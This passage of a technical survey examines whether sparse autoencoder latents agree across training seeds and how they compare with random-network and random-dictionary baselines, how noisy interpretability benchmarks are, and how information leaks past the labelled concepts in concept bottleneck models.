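Published figures for the same model can differ widely. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) also trained TopK SAEs on the third layer of Pythia-70M. Without any special penalty, fewer than 10 per cent of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7, compared with 64 per cent for Lim and colleagues. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries were twice as large, but this difference seems too small to explain the whole gap, so other training choices must matter too. A figure such as 30 or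 64 per cent shared latents therefore depends on the training recipe as much as on the model.

All these experiments may also overestimate agreement. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same data order for every run, which probably makes the dictionaries easier to match.

### Three explanations for the disagreement

Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs with the same objective will approach the same dictionary if they have enough data, training finds the best solution, and there is only one best solution. When two seeds produce different dictionaries, training may have stopped at a poor solution, several dictionaries may be equally good, or a run may have missed rare features by chance because it had too little data or too few latents. The theorem doesn't show which of these happens in practice.

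#### Poor optimisation

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima in the SAE's loss, where training can get stuck. The benefit of longer training supports this to some extent, because it shows that the dictionaries were still changing. But if bad luck in training were the main cause, some runs should turn out noticeably worse than others. Suvorikova and colleagues' five SAEs for their smallest model all left between 14.3 and 14.7 per cent of the variance unexplained, although their latents differed. The plateau in GPT-2 is another reason to doubt that more training would remove the disagreement.

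#### Several equally good descriptions

The reproducible subspace is the most direct evidence for this explanation, but Braun and colleagues found clear evidence of another kind. They trained some SAEs only to preserve the model's output, not to reconstruct the activation. These SAEs preserved the output well but learned quite different latents from different seeds. When the researchers also required the activations in later layers to stay close to the originals, the latents became similar across seeds again. Preserving the output alone had allowed many solutions, and the extra requirement ruled most of them out.

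More active latents reduce agreement, plausibly because they give an SAE more ways to combine latents into the same activation. Continuous features could also reduce agreement. If each latent covers a segment of a curve, each run can divide the curve differently, as Miao and colleagues suspected for position in 3D shapes.

Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours tended to be more stable, which complicates this explanation. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave room to rotate the latents. A latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours was the best single predictor of stability, and a randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than an unstable one 82 per cent of the time. To check that this didn't just reflect how densely the dictionary was packed, they randomly rotated the other run's dictionary, which kept its density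 but broke any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted stability no better than chance.

Crowded latents in this model seem to be real repeats. Finely spaced tiles could also produce crowded latents that match by direction, but a tile shifted by half its width would share only about half of its inputs with its best match, so the correlation of 0.90 suggests that few of the matches are tiles. Equally good alternatives are more likely among the isolated latents, which can still share a subspace if it has hundreds of dimensions.

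#### Rare features missed by chance

A dictionary with too few latents must leave out some features. If many rare features are about equally useful, the seed may determine which of them get a latent. Unstable latents do fire less often on average, and the well-described latent for Supreme Court citations looks like a real feature that the other run missed.

A rough calculation for Pythia 160M assumes that some latents return in every run and the rest are drawn at random from a single pool of rare features. If 58 per cent of latents are unmatched between two runs and 35 per cent are still unmatched after nine, each rare latent must have about a 7 per cent chance of appearing in any other run. Each dictionary has room for about 20,000 rare features, so the pool would contain roughly 290,000. That is possible, but the unmatched share should then eventually fall to zero as researchers add runs.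 The best-fitting curve levelled off instead, although nine runs are too few to settle the question.

Rarity is also a weak predictor of instability. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, a stable latent was more common than an unstable one only 61 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if rarity and stability were unrelated. So chance omissions probably explain some unmatched latents, but not most of them.

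The explanations can hold for different latents in the same dictionary. A variant of the stitching test that Leask and colleagues used across dictionary sizes could help separate them. An analyst would add an unmatched latent from one run to the dictionary from another and measure the change in reconstruction error. A lower error would suggest that the second dictionary missed a feature, while a higher error would suggest that it already had an equally good description. In the two-triangle example, adding a₁ to a dictionary that already contains b₂ and b₃ would raise the error, since a₁ = b₂ + b₃.

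### Making dictionaries agree

Using the same seed every time would trivially produce perfect agreement, but the result would reveal nothing about the model. Something similar can happen by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection for Gemma 2, had started from the same seed. An earlier study had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the study's positive results probably depended on the shared seed.

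#### Tying latents to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, improve agreement by restricting where latents can point. They first use k-means to summarise the activations in 32,000 centres, C. The dictionary D then consists of weighted averages of these centres, plus a small correction Λ:

D = WC + Λ

The weights in each row of W can't be negative and must add up to 1. On the image model DINOv2, the average similarity between paired latents from different seeds rose from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93 with this method, while the variance explained hardly changed (89.5 and 89.3 per cent). Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations but could not get competitive reconstructions.

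Much of this agreement may come from the method itself. In the published pseudocode, the centres stay fixed and each latent starts at its own centre. Two runs with the same centres therefore start from the same dictionary, whatever their seeds, and the constraint keeps them from moving far from it. High similarity between them is evidence that the method is repeatable, but not that the model uses the learned directions.

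Fel and colleagues need evidence for that which doesn't involve agreement, and they offer two tests. The first compares latents with the directions that an image classifier uses to recognise each class. In ResNet50, the best match for each class had an average similarity of 0.62 with their method, compared with 0.31 for a TopK SAE of the same size. This test may favour their method, because it builds latents from averages, and a classifier's direction for "rabbit" tends to point towards the average rabbit activation.

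The other test is harder to explain in this way. The researchers made collages of four objects and checked whether any single latent indicated each object's presence. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94 per cent for their method, 81 per cent for TopK and 77 per cent for K-means, which consists only of averages. But the researchers set the number of latents to the true number of objects, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

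#### Penalties that shrink the dictionary

Jedryszek and Crook add a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. In Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live latents meeting a strict matching rule in all three runs from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. With 40 active latents, however, the penalty also left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, so the number of shared latents grew much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

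They suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a better dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might learn similar latents, but they did not test this. Their other results still give a reason to value the surviving latents. With the penalty, adding a latent's direction to the model's activation changed the model's text in the expected way 13 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent without it. This comparison includes only latents with valid descriptions, which were all of the sampled latents without the penalty but only 185 of 300 with it.

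#### Pooling latents that agreed on their own

Gerasimov and colleagues combine several SAEs after training, without changing the individual runs. They pool the latents, remove near-duplicates and keep the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had slightly better descriptions, but it did slightly worse on two tests of targeted interventions.

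The agreement is better evidence here, because nothing in training pushed the runs to agree. It shows that these latents don't depend on the starting point. They could still depend on the SAE design, dictionary size or data order that the runs shared. The combined dictionary's stability isn't further evidence, because the researchers selected its latents for being stable.

Selecting for stability also has a drawback, which the two triangles illustrate. If every run covers a plane with different latents, those latents all have low reappearance probabilities, and the selection will leave most of them out. The pooled dictionary would then represent the plane poorly, even though the plane is real and every run finds it. Further training would have to fill the gap with new directions that are just as arbitrary. Something like this may have happened in GPT-2, where every selected latent had a reappearance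 probability of about 0.3 or more before the further training, and some had moved closer to zero afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that directions with low stability can be useful for reconstruction. For a region like this plane, it would be better to report the whole subspace than any of the individual latents that span it.

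## Dictionaries tested against random networks and random directions

A latent that recurs in every run doesn't depend on the random seed, but it could reflect either something the network learned or something already in the text, because every run used the same network and text. To check, researchers can train an SAE on a network with random weights, or freeze part of the SAE during training. Random concept lists serve as a similar check for concept bottlenecks, as do control tasks for probes. If the units look just as meaningful under these controls, then looking meaningful isn't evidence of learned structure.

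### Dictionaries for untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions, some with changes to the token embeddings that the first layer receives.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
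|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | trained | random |
| Fully randomised | random | random |
| Before training | initial values | initial values |
| Noise control | new noise each time a token occurs | trained |

In the two randomised versions, the random numbers had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced.

Heap and colleagues scored the interpretability of 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE. For each latent, a language model read the texts that activated it most strongly and wrote a description. The model then used the description to judge whether the latent was active on marked tokens in new examples. The score is the chance that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

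For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction was also similar in the two versions. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. So the scores can sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones, but not reliably.

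One measure did separate the versions. For each latent, Heap and colleagues worked out what share p_t of its activity fell on each token t, and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it stayed low, because most latents were active on only one or a few tokens. High entropy alone proves nothing, since the noise control had the highest entropy. But only the trained model had latents that were active on many tokens and still matched their descriptions.

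### Readable units from the text alone

One latent from layer 20 of a fully randomised network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another, from a network before training, responded to "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches or running shoes. Both latents are easy to describe, although neither network had learned anything about towns, superheroes or shoes. By contrast, the strongest examples for a latent in layer 8 of the trained model all contained "Development" after "Economic", which suggests that this latent depends on context.

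A random network can produce the first kind of latent because it treats the same token in much the same way each time. Each token is also rare, and SAEs are trained to find directions that are rarely active. The SAE for the largest model had about 262,000 latents, roughly five times the number of tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, so it had room for one latent per token. When the noise control broke the link between a token and its activation, the readable latents disappeared, even though the other weights were trained.

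The simplest case can be written out. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions from a list, x = Dz + ε, where z is mostly zeros and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions change from D to WD, but the same few entries of z are active on the same inputs. Random weights therefore pass the sparse structure of the text on to the next layer. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a small random network with a nonlinear step can add sparse structure of its own. They leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

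On this account, the SAE described the random network correctly, because that network does keep track of which token it has read. But a readable latent would not be evidence of learning. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted the results but attributed them partly to how the descriptions were produced. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and they cite a 2024 study of chess-playing networks in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A chess concept such as a fork need not match any single symbol in the record of a game, so a random network is less likely to represent it just by passing on its input.

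### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the dictionary instead. They first tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Every SAE had the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

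On real activations nobody knows the true directions, so the researchers built three handicapped SAEs for comparison:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value. The encoder, which decides when latents are active, learns normally.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
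- In the frozen encoder, random directions determine what each latent responds to. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The main test used dictionaries with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing rows show how accurately a classifier can recognise a concept, such as a profession or a language, from the single most relevant latent or the five most relevant. For example, causal editing replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. The figures are for BatchTopK, averaged over three seeds.

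| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Descriptions predicted the activity of fully trained latents with 0.90 accuracy, compared with 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, so these measures can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

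"Match" somewhat overstates the result, because no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder came closest in probing, and the soft-frozen decoder came closest on the other measures. Across two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

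The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. In 2,304 dimensions, a random start r is almost perpendicular to any given feature direction f. The rule still allows the latent to move to

0.8r + 0.6f

which has a similarity of about 0.6 to f, whereas two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the starting points have practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of a given feature. That shows the latent can't match the feature closely, but it can still learn a good deal about it. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.3, variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

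The encoder determines when a latent is active, and descriptions and probes both depend on this, so freezing the encoder is the harsher test of both. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents had a description score above 0.7. This is far worse than the trained SAE, whose average score was 0.90, but it shows that some random directions are readable.

Causal editing has a different weakness. Its score is the average of how well an edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails completely at the first and succeeds completely at the second. On Llama, one frozen SAE explained no variance and did no better than guessing in probing, yet it scored 0.49 in causal editing, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.53. The small gaps on Llama and on the later Gemma layer are therefore weak evidence about whether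 the dictionaries are equally good.

### Which differences exceed the noise

Small differences between SAEs may come from the benchmark itself. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests in SAEBench, a standard collection, five times on the same Gemma SAE. If the scores have standard deviation s, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about

t · s · √2 ≈ 3.9s

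before the difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Here t is 2.78, the value for an s estimated from five runs.

This gives thresholds of 0.004 for causal editing, 0.012 for probing with five latents, 0.016 for descriptions and 0.035 for probing with one latent. The frozen decoder's deficit of 0.03 in one-latent probing is therefore within the noise, while its deficit of 0.05 with five latents is well above the threshold. The description gap of 0.02 looks just large enough, but Korznikov and colleagues' scores are probably noisier because they sampled 200 latents per SAE, while Chanin sampled 1,000. The thresholds also exclude variation from retraining the SAE. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, causal editing scores for the trained and soft-frozen SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 across seeds, which is much larger than the difference between 0.72 and 0.73.

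A repeatable score can still fail to measure a dictionary's quality. Two SAEBench tests remove the latents most closely linked to one attribute and measure the effect on classifiers. The first measures how much of a biased classifier's bias disappears. The second measures how much more the removal damages the classifier for that attribute than it damages classifiers for related attributes. With 500 latents removed, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on the bias test than 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. Probing did much better on the artificial data, where its scores tended to rise with dictionary quality. A version of probing with 113 tasks instead of five was the most reliable test overall.

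It is hard to distinguish similar SAEs even with the better tests. Chanin trained four variants that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than the noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A difference found in a single comparison of two similar designs may well come from the random seed.

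### What a description leaves out

Most description scores come from the two steps that Heap and colleagues used, in which a language model first explains the latent and then acts as judge. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that the score mixes the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the latent. For example, a person sees the pattern in the "Stark" latent immediately, but the explainer described it as nouns for people or things that possess or have authority over something.

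The choice of test examples matters just as much. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. Both are rare, so a random sample of text will probably contain neither. A judge who always answers "inactive" then gets a perfect score, and the description goes untested.

Korznikov and colleagues avoided this by using 50 active and 50 inactive examples per latent, but a balanced test makes a description look more precise than it is. Suppose the judge recognises 90 per cent of active texts and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of inactive ones, and so scores 0.90. If the latent is active in one ordinary text in a hundred, only about 8 per cent of the ordinary texts the judge matches to the description will activate it.

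Averages over randomly chosen latents also give the latents that contribute most no more weight than those that hardly ever matter. Zhang and Wang found that in dictionaries with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active ones typically supply about 8 per cent of all activation on an input. The latents that contribute most tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant, which these averages hide.

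Even a perfect description of when a latent is active leaves out the direction the latent adds to the activation, and later layers can respond only to that direction. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder of a trained SAE, so that each latent was active on the same inputs as before but added another latent's direction. A third SAE had random weights and the same average number of active latents.

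| Test | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Descriptions | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

After shuffling, the SAE no longer gave a usable account of what the model represents. Causal editing detected this, but the descriptions and probes did not. Both random-weight scores in the first two rows are well above chance, so a reader who didn't know the baseline might think 0.69 was a respectable result. But the trained SAE's lead of 0.10 in descriptions is far larger than the noise, so this kind of score can distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one, even though it failed to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

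### What a fair control holds constant

Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a random network tests whether a unit depends on what the model learned, while a random dictionary tests whether it depends on what the SAE learned. Either comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same, including the text, the dictionary size, the number of active latents, the length of training and the way descriptions are written and judged.

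A random network used as a control should match the trained network in the scale of its weights. Heap and colleagues found that their randomised models behaved more like the trained model than the untouched initial weights did, and they suspect that matching the scale explains this. If the random network also keeps the trained embeddings, the comparison isolates what the later layers add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a fully random network a low bar and suggests other comparisons, such as re-randomising one block of the network or using a partly trained copy.

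The strength of a random baseline also depends on how its directions are drawn. When Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's directions to match the spread of real activations, the variance explained rose from 0.43 to 0.57, but the same change cut it from 0.48 to 0.11 for the frozen encoder. They rightly used the better version of each, since a trained SAE can beat a weak baseline without having learned much.

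Interventions need controls of their own. If an analyst changes the latent strengths from z to z′ and passes the SAE's new reconstruction to the model, the result mixes the edit with the SAE's reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference to the original activation:

x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z)

The analyst should then compare the effect with the effects of an equally large change in another direction and of an edit expected to do nothing.

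An edit can change a model's output as expected without showing how the model handles a concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe such a case, found by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose direction c tracks a concept but later layers ignore it, while direction o affects the output but normally stays at zero. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. An analyst picks the direction (c + o)/√2 and copies the component along it from an activation where the concept is present to one where it is absent. This adds ½c + ½o, and the output changes because of o. The chosen direction correlates with the concept, but the model never used o to handle that concept. A random direction of the same length would probably have little effect, so the edit would also pass that control. To catch the error, the analyst has to split the direction into c and o and check whether o ever varies with the concept on ordinary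 inputs.

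## Concept bottlenecks and the information that leaks past their labels

An analyst who trains an SAE has to work out afterwards what each latent means and whether the model uses it. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the analyst instead names the concepts in advance, and the model has to compute its answer from their scores alone. But training only pushes each score to match its labels, so the score can also carry other information, which researchers call leakage.

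### Hard and soft concepts

Classifiers that predict attributes before the final answer date back to at least 2009, and Koh and colleagues formalised the approach as concept bottleneck models (CBMs) in 2020. Their version of a bird photo dataset is still a standard test. It has 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black, and the model has to identify which of 200 species each photo shows.

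CBMs are attractive partly because people can correct them. If the model misses an attribute, a user can change that attribute's score, and the answer updates. Researchers call this an intervention. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, which would be hard to communicate by editing pixels.

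*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of CBM by what the concept part passes on. A hard CBM passes on only yes or no, a soft CBM passes on a probability, such as 0.83, and a logit CBM passes on the raw number from which the sigmoid computes that probability, which can take any value.

The analyst also chooses how to train the model. In independent training, the part that predicts the answer learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the analyst trains the concept part first, then trains the answer part on the concept part's scores. In joint training, the analyst trains both parts at once and sets a weight λ on the concept errors. The answer influences the concept scores only in joint training.

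### Cutting a severity scale in half

Suppose the severity s of a disease is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The only concept is "severe", which means s is above 0.5. The model has to decide whether a patient needs surgery, which they do when s is above 0.75.

A hard concept allows at most 75 per cent accuracy in predicting who needs surgery, because nobody marked "no" needs it but only half of the patients marked "yes" do. A soft score that rises steadily with s allows 100 per cent, because the answer part can set its own threshold at 0.75. Both versions classify every patient correctly as severe or not severe.

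We can measure the leakage in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. The hard concept leaves a coin toss for half of the patients and no uncertainty for the others, while the soft score leaves no uncertainty at all:

I(answer; soft score | hard concept) = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bit

The soft version keeps the patient's position on the scale, which the hard version loses, but gives it a misleading name. A doctor who reads "severe: 0.6" would probably take it to mean a 60 per cent chance that the disease is severe, when in this model the number measures how severe the disease is.

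This also makes corrections risky. Suppose the doctor confirms that this patient is severe and sets the score to 1. The model had already classified the patient correctly, but its answer changes from "no surgery" to "surgery", which is wrong. If doctors set every patient's score to the true label, accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent.

In this example, the leakage comes from the choice of label. If the analyst had labelled severity as a number, the same score would contain no information beyond its label. A second yes-or-no concept, "s above 0.75", would also solve the problem for this task, but another task might depend on whether s is above 0.9.

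### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept's score can help predict the answer even if the concept is irrelevant to it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used a set of handwritten digits with no 4s or 5s and equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained one network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", then froze it and trained a second network to predict from those two probabilities whether each digit was odd or even.

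The correct label for both concepts was "no" on every image, so the labels alone allow only 50 per cent accuracy, but the second network reached 69 per cent. Joint training can't explain this, because the concept network never received any information about odd and even.

Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a probability depends on how far an image lies from the network's decision boundary, so it can vary even among images with the same verdict. The "4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and position along that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. The training images contained no 4s, so the network can't have learned what a 4 looks like, and the score was a rough measure of something else.

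#### Random concepts

Mahinpei and colleagues then replaced the named concepts with meaningless ones. They divided the space of images with randomly placed flat boundaries and labelled each image by which side of each boundary it fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time among 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
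| 2 | 65% | 72% |
| 5 | 72% | 81% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 50 | 78% | 90% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

A similar network that received the images directly reached 99 per cent. Soft concepts always did better than hard ones, but hard concepts still carried a good deal of information. Each cut alone gives little information, but several together narrow down where the image lies, just as many small clusters do. The hard version may have levelled off at 78 per cent because the cuts were nearly parallel. All their coefficients were positive, so each cut mostly separated images with a lot of ink from images with little.

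These results suggest that a bottleneck's accuracy is not reliable evidence that its concepts matter to the task. Accuracy also depends on the network's design. In another of the study's examples, three concepts allowed 74.5 per cent accuracy when used as labels and 95.9 per cent when used as soft scores. Passing the scores through a sigmoid reduced accuracy to 89.5 per cent, with the same data and concepts.

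#### Missing concepts

Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive, but gave the model concepts for only two of them. The two labels determine the answer when they agree, but when they differ it depends on the third number, so the labels alone allow at most 75 per cent accuracy. A jointly trained model exceeded 90 per cent. Each of its two concept scores also predicted whether the third number was positive, with a success measure of about 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5.

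The researchers added a spare score without a label, so that the model could store the missing information there instead of in the labeled scores. The spare score tracked the third number in some runs but not others. They also tried a method that makes scores uncorrelated, but each score still contained information about other concepts. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still closely related. For example, if z is spread evenly around zero, its correlation with z² is zero, although z determines z² completely.

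### Measuring the leak

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the information in a score with the information in its label. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) is

CTL = max(0, I(score; answer) − I(label; answer)) / H(answer)

where H(answer) is the uncertainty about the answer before the model sees anything. In the surgery example, a quarter of patients need surgery, so H(answer) is 0.81 bits and CTL is 0.5/0.81, or 0.62. Interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts. It is positive when two scores reveal more about each other than their labels do. Both measures are close to zero for hard CBMs.

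Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft CBMs on pictures of 3D shapes, and both were 100 per cent accurate on the concepts and on the answer. When they replaced all the concept scores with the true labels, one model's answer accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The other model, trained with a tenth as much weight on concept errors, fell to about 33 per cent.

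The researchers tested how well their measures correlated with this kind of loss across many models. They calculated the loss by subtracting each model's accuracy on the true labels from the accuracy of an answer part trained on those labels from the start. Across eight settings, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL, and from −0.06 to 0.82 for an older leakage score.

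The loss is itself an incomplete standard. In the surgery example it is zero, because an answer part trained on the true labels also reaches only 75 per cent. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that a poor result after interventions always indicates leakage, but a good result doesn't rule it out.

They found four main causes of leakage:

- The weight λ on concept errors is too small. Raising it reduces leakage, but not to zero.
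- The scores can express more than the labels. Logit CBMs leaked more than soft ones, and raising λ helped them less.
- The concept list is incomplete. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- The answer part is too simple for the task, so the concept scores have to do some of its work. This increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

Their medical example shows why an incomplete list of concepts is dangerous. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list. If the model learns to encode signs of spread in the grade score, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes the model's evidence of spread.

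#### Forty concepts for 158 classes

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) provides a more extreme case of an incomplete list. This collection of tests compares three hard and three soft designs on datasets of birds and of objects with labelled parts.

| Dataset | Hard CBMs | Soft CBMs | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
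| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

Hard concepts barely reduce accuracy on the bird dataset, because the 112 attributes contain enough information to identify the species. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and many classes share the same parts, so a classifier that receives the true concept labels reaches only about 12 per cent accuracy. Soft CBMs reached 71 to 75 per cent, so most of their success must come from information that isn't in the labels. This leak can't be detected from their concept accuracy, which was 98 or 99 per cent.

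Alshami and colleagues measured almost no CTL in the hard models and more in the soft ones. They suggest that high concept accuracy limits how much the soft models can leak, but the gap between 12 and 71 per cent makes that hard to accept. CTL is an average over concepts, so it can be small even when the total leakage is large. If 40 scores each contributed a separate fortieth of the information needed to identify the class, CTL would be about 0.025, yet the scores together would identify the class perfectly. It is safer to report the average together with the accuracy that the true labels allow.

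### Random phrases as concepts

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many newer CBMs use CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. The analyst writes a phrase for each concept, and the concept's score is the similarity between that phrase and the image. Nobody checks whether the concept is present in the image.

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) tested such a CBM with phrases drawn at random from a dictionary, the same kind of control as an SAE with random directions. The table compares the random phrases with phrases a language model wrote for each task, and with a linear classifier that uses CLIP's image representation directly.

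| Dataset | Phrases | Random phrases | Written for the task | Direct classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB (birds) | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, meaningful phrases added less than two percentage points. The reason is simple algebra. If z is CLIP's representation of an image and each row of C represents one phrase, the scores are Cz (up to scale), and a linear answer part W computes

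W(Cz) = (WC)z

This is just a linear classifier on z whose directions have to be combinations of the phrases. CLIP's representation has 512 entries, so 512 phrases that point in independent directions would let the answer part learn any linear classifier, whatever the phrases meant. Ten classes require far fewer phrases. Birds are the exception in the table, with a gain of 13 points, so the choice of phrases matters when the classes are hard to tell apart.

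The explanations can look odd even when the concept phrases are sensible. For a picture of a cat, one flat CBM's most active concepts included vehicle body paint and side doors.

Wang and Paschke tried to limit this with a decision tree in which each decision uses its own short list of phrases. The model might first separate animals from vehicles, then domesticated animals from wild ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 76.5 per cent with random phrases but was 91.6 per cent with meaningful ones. The model used about seven concepts per class, compared with about 57 for the flat version.

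The tree helps mainly by giving each decision fewer phrases. When the researchers gave every decision as many random phrases as the flat model had in total, the two were about equally accurate. Even 76.5 per cent accuracy is far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so the tree reduces leakage but doesn't remove it. The meaningful phrases can also be wrong about the image. For instance, the tree correctly identified a belted kingfisher, but one of its active concepts was "orange streaks", which the bird didn't have.

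### What hard concepts leave unsolved

Turning scores into yes or no seems to close the leak, but many recent hard CBMs don't use a single verdict. They draw many yes-or-no samples from the concept probabilities and average the resulting answers. This can let the probability back in. In the surgery example, suppose the model says "yes" to the concept with probability s, and the answer part gives surgery a probability of 0.6 after a "yes" and 0.2 after a "no". The average is

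0.6s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.4s

which exceeds 0.5 exactly when s is above 0.75. Each sample is discrete, yet the model is right for every patient.

In practice, the models in CBM-Bench seem to make little use of this. The hard designs for PartImageNet stayed below the 12 per cent that the true labels allow. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) also reports that a new design with binary concepts doesn't leak.

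#### Concepts that occur together

Park's design addresses another weakness of standard CBMs, which treat each concept as independent of the others once the model has seen the image. But a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat, so correcting one concept should affect the other. Park adds a set of latent classes, each with its own typical combination of concepts. When a user corrects a concept, the model shifts weight towards the classes that fit the correction and updates the other concepts.

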